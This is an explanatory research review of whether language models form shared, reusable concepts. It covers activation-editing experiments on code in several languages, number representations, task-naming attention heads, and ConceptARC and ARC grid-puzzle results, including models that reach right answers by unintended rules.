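- Installation supplies something that is missing. The prompt names Rust but no function, and the edit adds the function.
- Composition starts from a prompt that names neither a function nor a language, and adds a separate edit for each.

In the composition test, for example, the edit for digit sums came from languages other than Haskell, and the edit for Haskell came from functions other than digit sums. The model had to combine the two edits to write a working Haskell program that adds up digits.

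Christensen and colleagues ran these tests on the three models that had performed best without the description, two from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. They also tested RWKV-7, a recurrent network, which carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. Each test of function and language had 36 trials, and each test that involved strategy had 72. Edits measured in other languages generally had most of the effect of edits measured in the same language. Combining edits for function and language also worked well, but adding a third edit for strategy made success much rarer. The edits had no comparable effect on Pythia, an older model with little training on code.

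These results bear on whether the models use their representations of functions and languages, as well as whether they have them. The edited activations determined which program the model wrote, and in the transport and installation tests the model no longer had access to the description. The results support the additive grade, at least approximately, for functions and languages in these models.

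### Four functions and one place to look

The main tests covered only four functions: the sum of a number's digits, their product, the sum of their squares, and how many of them are even. All four go through a number digit by digit, so switching from one to another may change only one step. The tests provide little evidence about functions that have less in common, such as sorting a list and finding a route through a graph.

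The choice of models also favoured the method, because the method can work only if a model stores the task at the shared ending. When Christensen and colleagues made the same edits to Mistral-Small-3.2, most failed. That model may have reusable representations elsewhere, perhaps at the description or in the program it has already written. The results show that some models have additive representations at the shared ending, but not how common they are.

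The prompts that supplied an edit also described each function in exactly the same words as the prompt that received it. When the researchers used paraphrases in further tests, most edits still worked, but the success rate fell, especially when an edit came from the same language as the prompt. The edits evidently carried some information about the wording.

### One example in one language

A model could also learn a function from a program instead of a description. Christensen and colleagues showed each model one program and ended the prompt with a request for the same algorithm. They saved the activations at this request, copied them into a prompt with no example, and only then named a different language. This method resembles Geiger and colleagues' interchange intervention.

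They invented names for four functions. "Vantril" counts the different digits in a number, and "thulep" subtracts the smallest digit from the largest. "Kanex" adds 1 to each digit and sums the results, and "faromin" does the same but includes each different digit only once. Each function had 90 language pairs, with one language for the example and one for the target. The researchers transplanted a state only if the model had already succeeded on that pair with the example hidden, or with it visible for RWKV-7.

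| Model | Pairs that qualified, of 360 | Correct after the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 | 263 (93%) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 260 | 248 (95%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 | 173 (98%) |
| RWKV-7 | 307 | 307 (100%) |

Without the transplant, no model wrote the right function. But the percentages leave out the pairs that didn't qualify. If those count as failures, Qwen's rate falls to 48% and Gemma-4-31B's to 73%.

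The transplanted state was usually not a copy of the example. When the target language matched the example's, Gemma-4-31B repeated the program exactly in 39 of 40 cases if it could see the example. With the example hidden, it never did, but 31 of its 40 programs were correct. RWKV-7, by contrast, still repeated 35 of 40 programs exactly after a transplant. Its memory therefore seems to hold something close to a copy, and its perfect score may come more from translation than from a shared representation.

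Christensen and colleagues averaged the "kanex" states from several languages and gave the result to Gemma-4-31B. In all ten target languages, the model wrote a plain digit sum and left out the step of adding 1 to each digit, which states from single examples had mostly preserved. In this model, the digit sum apparently had a common form across languages, but the extra step did not. The same averaging worked in nine or ten of the ten languages in the other three models.

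### Nine examples in Python

Fine-tuning can show whether learning something in one language also changes what a model does in others. Kumar and colleagues raised the same question about calculus and physics.

Christensen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one invented function in Python, using only nine examples that combined three wordings of the request with three versions of the program. The models then had to write the function in nine other languages. For each function, the capable models succeeded in more than one new language, but not in all nine. Pythia learned the function in Python but couldn't write it in any other language, even those it could already use.

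This is evidence of transfer between languages, but the models may not have learned a new computation. They could probably count the different digits in a number already, and the fine-tuning may only have taught them that people call this "vantril". Even so, they must have linked the name to something they can also use in other languages. Park's network, by contrast, learned the locations of new cities from questions about distance but could not use that information in other tasks.

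### Java with a Haskell accent

The additive equation is only an approximation. When Christensen and colleagues applied a strategy edit measured in Haskell to a model writing Java, the model sometimes produced valid Java in a style more typical of Haskell. When asked directly for the same strategy in Java, it wrote a different program. The edit therefore carried something about Haskell as well as the strategy. The researchers correct for this by adding a term that depends on both strategy and language, an interaction that the additive grade rules out.

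The strategy was the hardest part to combine with the others, which makes sense because a strategy doesn't mean quite the same thing in every language. Haskell, for example, has no ordinary loops, so programmers express repetition in other ways. The strategy is more closely tied to the language than the function is.

The researchers found a similar limit when they treated operations as parts of functions. They measured how the model's state for a digit sum changes when the sum is also squared, then added that change to the states for the product of the digits and the largest digit. The model then squared both results, but only when they applied the edit at moderate strength.

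A larger test used four such modifiers, including doubling the result and adding 1 to it. Each edit came from functions, languages and wordings that all differed from those in the prompt it was applied to. The edits succeeded in 111 of 160 cases in RWKV-7, 88 in Qwen, and 71 and 48 in the two Gemma models. None of the control edits worked. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the modifier still appeared somewhere in the faulty program. Squaring and doubling were thus partly independent of context, but less so than the main tests suggest for whole functions.

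### Why one copy takes less room than twenty

Christensen and colleagues also explain why training might produce shared representations. They treat training data as a mixture of sources, an idea that Ray, Riechers and Shai develop in detail in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*. A text that opens with "Do not make" might come from an instruction manual or a Reddit thread, and it would continue differently in each. To predict the next word, a model has to infer which source the text comes from and track what is happening within that source.

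Suppose 20 sources all contain the same mechanism, as programs in 20 languages might all add up digits. Tracking the mechanism takes 10 numbers, and tracking what is peculiar to each source takes 5 more. A network with a separate copy of the mechanism for each source needs 20 × (10 + 5), or 300 numbers. A network with one shared copy can make the same predictions with 10 + 20 × 5, or 110. With *K* sources, sharing saves *K* − 1 copies of the mechanism, which is 19 copies of 10 numbers each in this example.

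This supports the claim that agents with limited memory need shared concepts, but only if the mechanism is the same in every case. If containment works partly differently for jars, folders and countries, the network still needs separate space to represent those differences. The argument is also about space in a network's activations, and doesn't directly show that sharing reduces the number of weights or examples the network needs.

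The calculation assumes that a network can represent independent parts side by side. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this with five hidden processes running at once. Each token encoded what all five had just produced, and nothing in the training data showed that the code had parts. Predicting each process requires two numbers, so representing the five separately takes 10 numbers (5 × 2). Each process has three underlying states, so representing every combination of states takes 242 numbers (3⁵ − 1).

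After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, whereas the combined representation would have needed 135. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results, so lack of room can't explain why they represented the processes separately.

The separate form loses no predictive accuracy as long as the processes are independent once the tokens are known. When Shai and colleagues made the processes depend on one another in a way that broke this condition, the separate form gave worse predictions. The networks still adopted it early in training, then gradually used more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. Transformers apparently tend to divide things into parts even before there is evidence that the division is right. This could help an agent handle new combinations, but it could also lead the agent to treat two things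 as independent when they aren't.

### Two networks that predict equally well

Christensen and colleagues built a small artificial version of programming to test whether shared mechanisms in the data are enough to produce reusable representations. Each sequence used one of three "functions" and one of eight "languages". The function determined the pattern of symbols. In one function, every third symbol was usually the sum of the previous two, modulo 3. The language determined which tokens stood for the symbols, but 80% of the time it used tokens shared by all eight languages. The sequences also contained runs of blank tokens, which represented the shared ending.

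The researchers trained two kinds of transformer on these sequences. Each layer could attend only to the current position and the seven before it in one kind, and to the whole sequence in the other. The two came almost equally close to the best possible predictions, with an average excess prediction error of about 0.0008 nats.

They then hid everything before the blanks and repeated the three tests. In composition, the network with limited attention succeeded 99% of the time and the other network 9% of the time. Even when the second network had received the correct prompt from the start, it succeeded only 8% of the time once that prompt was hidden, so it had stored almost nothing about the task at the blanks. It could normally attend to the earlier tokens, so it did not have to carry the information forward.

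Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a reusable state at a particular point in a network. The second network may still have had a reusable representation of the function at the earlier tokens, which these tests couldn't examine. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of limited attention, because the first network had eight layers and the second had four. But it shows that data with shared mechanisms can lead a network to form additive representations without being told what the parts are. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that language models formed their additive representations for the same reason.

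### The numbers from 1 to 9

In all these experiments, the context was mainly a programming language, which changes how a model expresses a function but not what the function does. A number such as 3 can be used in very different ways, such as a quantity of apples, the successor of 2 or an example of an odd number. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared how language models represent the numbers from 1 to 9 in tasks like these.

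The researchers wrote five sentences for each task, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three", and recorded the activation at the number. They used two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, along with Qwen2.5 and a version of it trained further on mathematics. They then compared the tasks in three ways.

Subspace overlap is the share of the variation in one task's activations that lies along the main directions of variation in the other's. Disparity measures how far apart the two sets of activations remain after one is rotated, shifted and rescaled to match the other as closely as possible. The third measure looks for a weighted sum of the activations in one task that rises and falls with a weighted sum in the other. It then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations within the pairs.

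Suppose one task represents 1, 2 and 3 as (1, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), while another represents them as (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 4). The overlap is zero because the points vary only in the first coordinate in one task and only in the second in the other. But rotating one set of points by 90 degrees makes it match the other exactly, so the disparity is zero and the correlation is 1.

The real results were similar. In the mathematical version of Qwen, the overlap between tasks was usually below 0.2, though it reached 0.36 to 0.42 for finding the next number and finding the previous one. Across the models, the average disparity was about 0.010. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the numbers, so that a 3 in one task might correspond to a 7 in another, the disparity rose to between 0.077 and 0.273. The correlations in the mathematical model were mostly between 0.80 and 0.90, but lower for deciding whether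 a number is odd and whether it is prime.

The low overlap is evidence against the additive grade. If each task added the same list to every number, the numbers would vary in the same directions in every task, and the overlap would be close to 1. But differences between the five sentences may explain some of the gap, because the researchers didn't average them out for this measure. The low disparity and high correlations are evidence for the mappable grade.

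With so many dimensions in each activation, though, a linear map could match nine numbers even if the model represented them in unrelated ways in different tasks. Five sentences for each number would give 45 points per task, but that may still be too few. If two sets of 45 points were unrelated, comparing *n* directions in each would give an average squared correlation of about *n*/44. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 with 10 directions and about 0.83 with 30, and the latter is as high as many of the real results. Hu and colleagues kept enough directions to account for 95% of the variation, so their correlations are hard to interpret without a comparison with shuffled numbers.

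The disparity is better evidence because rotation doesn't change the relative distances between points, so it can't make arbitrary arrangements match, and because the shuffled numbers provide a fair comparison. A stricter test of the mappable grade would fit the map to eight of the numbers and check whether it places the ninth correctly.

Even a perfect match between tasks might only reflect their shared input. Every task that contains the digit 3 starts from the same word vector. Earlier research that Hu and colleagues cite found that such vectors place nearby numbers close together before the model has processed any context. Comparing digits with words partly avoids this problem, since "3" and "three" start from different vectors. In the mathematical model, a two-dimensional plot showed the digits and words in nearly parallel rows, as expected if the change of format were additive, but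 the two dimensions captured only a limited part of the variation.

None of these measurements shows that a model uses the shared arrangement. Hu and colleagues didn't alter any activations, so they can't tell whether anything in the models translates a number from one task to another. Researchers could test this with an experiment like Christensen and colleagues', in which they would translate the change from 3 to 4 in a counting sentence into the form used for arithmetic and check whether the answer to a sum changes accordingly.

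### Components that name the task

Another approach is to look for parts of a network that take part in several tasks. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, looked for neurons that were active whenever a program contained a certain construct, such as a "for" loop. The study compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs in Python and Rust in two models, DeepSeek-Coder and a Qwen model. One model shared neurons between the languages in six pairs and the other in all seven. DeepSeek-Coder shared almost twice as much as the Qwen model, so the amount of sharing depends on the model as well as the languages. The signal specific to each construct was clearest around layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek-Coder and layers 17 to 19 in the Qwen model. Shared neurons don't establish any of the four grades, because the same neurons can form different patterns.

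A transformer has components called attention heads, each of which moves information from some positions in the text to others. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found heads whose output, when translated into words, describes the task. One head's output corresponds most closely to "cities" when the prompt is about the capital of Japan, and to "companies" when the prompt is about which company makes a product.

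The researchers compared two ways of prompting a model for the same task. One describes the task, as in "The capital city of Japan is", while the other only gives examples, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were shared between the two. Related tasks, such as different kinds of factual questions, also had many heads in common, but unrelated tasks such as translation often used others. The definition was fairly loose, since a head counted if one of its ten closest words described the task in at least a tenth of the prompts. The 73% figure covers only prompts that the model answered correctly.

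To find out whether the heads affect answers, Yang and colleagues copied their average outputs into a prompt that gave no task, such as "Japan:". Outputs from descriptions and from examples of the task had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. Copying the outputs recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. For these heads, the representation of a task is therefore close to the identical grade across the two kinds of prompt, since later parts of the model could use either version without translation. But the heads can't fully account for the model's performance, especially on tasks where copying their outputs recovered only 10% of it.

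More of these heads were active in prompts that the model answered correctly, and their outputs were larger. Increasing the outputs corrected some of the wrong answers. A model may therefore have a shared representation of a task and still fail because a certain wording activates it too weakly. In other cases, a second task interfered. One prompt gave "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea" as examples, then asked who makes the Bluesmobile, a car built by Dodge. The second example could be about a product's maker or its country, and the model answered "America".

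### The same head reads a different fact

Tasks can share a component without sharing what it represents, as with the head that corresponds to "cities" in one task and "companies" in another. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) studied this with tasks that use exactly the same facts. Each prompt described three possible arrows between points (A to B, B to C and A to C) and stated which were present. One task was to decide whether the arrows form a path from A through B to C. Another was to decide whether an arrow leads directly from A to C.

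The researchers slightly changed the output of one attention head and measured how later parts of the model responded. The effects differed between the tasks in all five models they tested. In one small model, the first head's influence on the third more than doubled when the question changed from one about the path to one about the direct arrow, although the facts and the weights stayed the same.

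The researchers then switched the task without changing the prompt. Some prompts asked whether the arrow in fact 1 was present, and others asked about fact 2. The researchers calculated the average difference between the activations for the two questions and added it to an early layer while a model processed a question about fact 1. A Gemma model and a Qwen model both answered about fact 2 instead. Across edits in both directions, each model gave the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers. Random changes of the same kind did not change the answers.

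The edit also changed what individual heads responded to. In Gemma, the share of one head's response that came from fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points, leaving almost nothing for the other two facts. This change isn't additive, because if the question only added a fixed list to the head's output, the output would depend on fact 2 equally under either question. It isn't mappable either, because a context that removes nearly all trace of a fact can't be reversed.

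But this is true of that head's output, not of the whole model. The facts came before the question in these prompts, and the models compute each activation only from the text up to its position, so the activations at the facts were the same for both questions. The question could affect only how later processing used them. A head that reads whichever fact the question asks about could even be a general component for reading facts. So a change in a component's role doesn't by itself count against shared concepts.

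No single head controlled the switch. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored one head to its original output after the edit, they undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer. The two models also differed in how much the task affected the link between heads. The researchers used either a rule fitted to the current task or the average of both tasks' rules to predict how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one. Compared with the average, the task's own rule reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

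## Whether models apply one concept across different problems

If a model has a concept of INSIDE, it should be able to apply that concept to many problems that have nothing else in common, much as Evans's generality constraint requires of thoughts. Researchers can test this without examining the model's internals by giving it many different puzzles about containment.

### Sixteen concepts in coloured grids

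Most of these puzzles follow the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. People see the colours, while language models usually receive a table of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic ideas about objects, small numbers and shapes, including containment.

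A solver that gets one counting puzzle right may have found some other rule that happens to work. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "center" and "count", and made ten puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle. A single shortcut is unlikely to work for all ten puzzles because they apply the concept in different ways. For sameness, the solver must keep only the objects that have the same shape in one puzzle, keep the lines that run in the same direction in another, and compare two halves of a grid in a third.

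In 2023, people solved 91% of the grid puzzles testing the concept "inside and outside" within three tries. GPT-4 solved 10%, and the winner of a 2020 ARC competition, a program that searched for sequences of grid operations from a hand-written set of 142, solved 57%. On every concept, people averaged at least 83% and GPT-4 scored no more than 33%. People who made mistakes often still clearly understood the concept. For example, one person correctly extended a line to the edge of the grid but also turned the original line into a solid rectangle.

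### A line inside a rectangle

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) includes an "inside and outside" puzzle in which the solver has to turn a line green if another object encloses it. Suppose the first pair of grids shows a hollow yellow rectangle with a short red line inside it, near the middle of the grid, and a long blue line outside. Only the red line turns green. Many other rules also fit this pair, such as recolouring red lines, the shortest line or the line nearest the middle.

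Suppose the next pair has a long blue line inside a rectangle in one corner and a short red line in the middle of the grid, outside the rectangle. This time the blue line turns green, so those three rules fail, but the rule about being inside still works. In another of these puzzles, the solver must remove coloured cells that lie between two lines. It involves no rectangle and no recolouring, but people would still see it as a puzzle about containment.

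### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid doesn't show which rule the solver used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to state their rule along with each answer to the ConceptARC puzzles. They called a rule intended if it used the concept the puzzle was about, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. The human results in the table come from the 2023 study, which used the same puzzles, and count only first tries.

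| Solver | Grids right | Intended rule, among right grids | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |

The researchers couldn't classify the remaining rules, which for people came to 19%. Without those, 91% of people's rules were intended.

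Many of the unintended rules used the digits that stood for colours. In one puzzle, the solver had to give the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule, which gave the right answer, was to find the digits that occurred least often and return the second smallest of them. People couldn't have used such a rule because they saw pictures. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits.

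Unintended rules are also less reliable. Judging by the figures for o3, intended rules led to the right grid about 96% of the time, compared with about 55% for unintended ones.

An unintended rule may still capture the intended concept. For one "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. This is close to a mathematical definition of containment, on which a point is inside an outline if every path from it to the edge crosses the outline, although Beger and colleagues treat the rule as a stand-in for the concept. But the rule has gaps. If a solid magenta square three cells wide lay outside every outline, its central cell would touch only magenta cells, so the rule would leave it in place. The rule would also treat an open jar as containing nothing, because a path leads out through the top, and it could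 not apply to a file in a folder, which has no grid around it.

A model's stated rule may not be what produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in over 90% of cases, but this doesn't show that the rule produced the grid. The rules also varied between runs. When each model did 48 of the grids three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. In the run shown in the table, o3 gave an intended rule for about 57% of all grids, but across its runs with different settings, it gave one at least once for 86% of them. A model that uses a shortcut may therefore be able to use the concept too.

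Models also sometimes stated the intended rule but gave the wrong answer. When o3 received pictures instead of digits, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the grids but got only 29% right. Gemini stated it for 24% and got 6% right. Many of the errors came from misreading the picture, such as getting the size of the grid wrong. Counting right answers can therefore overstate or understate a model's grasp of a concept.

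### Ten grids for every puzzle

ConceptARC has only three test grids per puzzle, so luck can affect scores a lot, and recent models may have seen its puzzles in training, since they have been public since 2023. Mondorf and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates new puzzles by combining a layout (such as a rectangle with lines around it), a way of selecting objects (such as those inside the rectangle) and an operation (such as turning them green). They used it to make 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts, and gave every puzzle three examples and ten test grids. People reviewed all the puzzles and corrected the 6% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

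The best of the eight language models tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the grids right. It scored highest on "center" (83.27%) and lowest on "count" (33.30%). On "inside and outside" it got 58.03%, slightly less than Google's Gemma-4-31B. It solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%, and no other model solved all ten more often. The puzzles themselves don't explain most of these failures, because in 69% of them each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model.

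The low score for counting may reflect trouble drawing the answer more than trouble counting. On the original ConceptARC puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B got 91% of the "count" grids right. In those puzzles, the solver usually draws the count as a separate bar, while in the new ones it draws the count as a stripe over the existing grid. A solver that can count should manage both, but it may make more mistakes when it also has to reproduce the rest of the grid. The original puzzles may also have been in the model's training data.

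A model that fails some of a puzzle's ten grids may know only part of the rule, or it may know the whole rule and make mistakes applying it. Both can produce the same scores. Suppose one model finds the right rule in 60% of puzzles but makes mistakes applying it on 9% of those puzzles' grids, and in the other 40% has a partial rule that works on 22% of grids. It would get about 63% of all grids right, and all ten right in about 23% of puzzles. A second model that never makes mistakes applying its rules would get the same scores if it found the right rule in 23% of puzzles and had partial rules that worked on about half the grids in the rest.

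### Slips and partial rules

Wrong answers sometimes show which of these happened. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) started from a program that solves an ARC puzzle and had a language model propose small changes to it. They kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the same wrong grid as a person or model had given. They found such programs for about half of the wrong answers from people and about half of those from models. One person's answer, for example, matched a program that picks the rightmost object instead of the least common one. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so the person appears to have used a partial rule.

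But the method can't measure how common partial rules are. LeGris and colleagues had first removed human answers that looked like procedural mistakes. Also, of the human errors they could reproduce, only 23% matched programs that fitted at least one example. Someone who had inferred a rule would probably have checked it against an example, so some of the programs may have matched the errors by coincidence.

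Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the new puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, far more than any of the language models. The network could evidently carry out most of the rules but couldn't learn them from three examples. Language models start with far more knowledge, so their failures may have a different cause.

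Another way to check for a missing rule is to have a model use the same rule in different ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) gave five models the examples from 400 ARC puzzles. Besides solving the usual test grid, each model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, make a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one. The models got 63–89% of the usual test grids right, but passed all five other tests on only 21–58% of puzzles.

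When a model wrote a correct program but failed one of the other tests, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time, so it usually wasn't following the rule it had written. The researchers take this as a sign that a model can write a rule correctly without having the understanding this suggests. But each test took place in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the examples and may have come up with a different one.

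A further experiment suggests that much of the problem is inconsistency. It used 20 puzzles on which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tests. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it took each of the five tests again, and in 20.2% when it took a single test five times. Without the test of making a new pair, which gave erratic results, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. On these puzzles, changing how the model had to use the rule added little to the failures that repetition alone produced.

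### Recolouring, removing and moving

To see what the models represent, Mondorf and colleagues recorded a model's activation just after it had read a puzzle's three examples. They repeated this with eight different sets of examples for each puzzle and averaged the results. They then compared each puzzle with two others, one with the same label and one with a different label, and checked whether its activation was closer to that of the puzzle with the same label. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

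In Qwen3.5-27B, the early layers grouped puzzles mainly by layout, and later layers mainly by operation. At layer 39, puzzles that shared an operation were closer together in 73.4% of comparisons. The figure was 64.5% for puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts, 62.5% for a shared layout and 57.7% for a shared way of selecting objects. When the researchers compared puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations fell only to 71.6%, so appearance alone didn't explain the result. Other models showed a similar pattern.

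The models therefore seem to reuse something across puzzles, but it is closer to an operation such as recolouring, removing or moving than to most of the 16 concepts that people named. Half of those concepts, such as "copy", are also operations. The other half, such as "inside and outside", mainly determine which objects the rule applies to, and the way objects were selected had the weakest effect on how the puzzles grouped.

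The models may still have the concept INSIDE. Suppose two numbers represent each puzzle. Recolouring what is inside something is (10, 1), recolouring what is above something is (10, 0), removing what is inside is (0, 1) and removing what is above is (0, 0). The two recolouring puzzles are close together, and the two puzzles about being inside are far apart. Yet replacing "above" with "inside" always adds (0, 1), so INSIDE is additive. The operation changes the activation more than the concept does. The small network trained from scratch shows something similar. It put puzzles about growing objects in one group whatever their concept, and within that group it separated "inside" from "outside" and "above" from "below".

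It is also unclear whether people would group the puzzles any differently. A person who had to choose among the names of the 16 concepts picked the intended one for 97% of the puzzles, but nobody asked people to sort the puzzles freely. The researchers also measured activations but didn't change them the way Christensen and colleagues did with programs, so we don't know whether the models use these groupings to solve puzzles.

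### What near-perfect scores rule out

Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with public weights, so that others could reproduce the results. The strongest systems would probably do much better on the 1,600 new puzzles, because they do much better on ARC. According to *Results*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the official tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original kind of puzzle, in November 2026. They scored between 93.8% and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer relative of the best model in the study, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

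Such scores limit how often a system can rely on unintended rules that often fail. If these rules failed about 45% of the time, as o3's did, a system that used them on more than about 3% of puzzles would score below 98.5%. The official tests allow two tries per grid, which loosens this limit somewhat. A stronger system might also find unintended rules that fail less often.

Familiarity with the format may account for part of a high score. When Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits that represent colours in ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?", the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from about 79% to 65%. The colours are arbitrary, so the change shouldn't affect a solver that reasons about objects, unless the symbols are harder for it to process. They haven't published the same test for the newest systems.

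ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels in the test's unfamiliar games. It wrote compact notes in its own shorthand, such as a list of how far to extend or retract each part of a mechanism. These notes are good evidence that Astra forms a usable model of each game. But they concern individual games, so they don't show whether it carries a concept from one game to the next.

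None of the official scores show whether a system used the same concept in several puzzles, because they only count solved puzzles. Researchers could give the strongest systems groups of puzzles about one concept, such as INSIDE, and ask for their rules, but they would need access to the activations to find out whether a system used one representation of INSIDE for the whole group. Even then, the result would apply only to coloured grids, which are a single domain.
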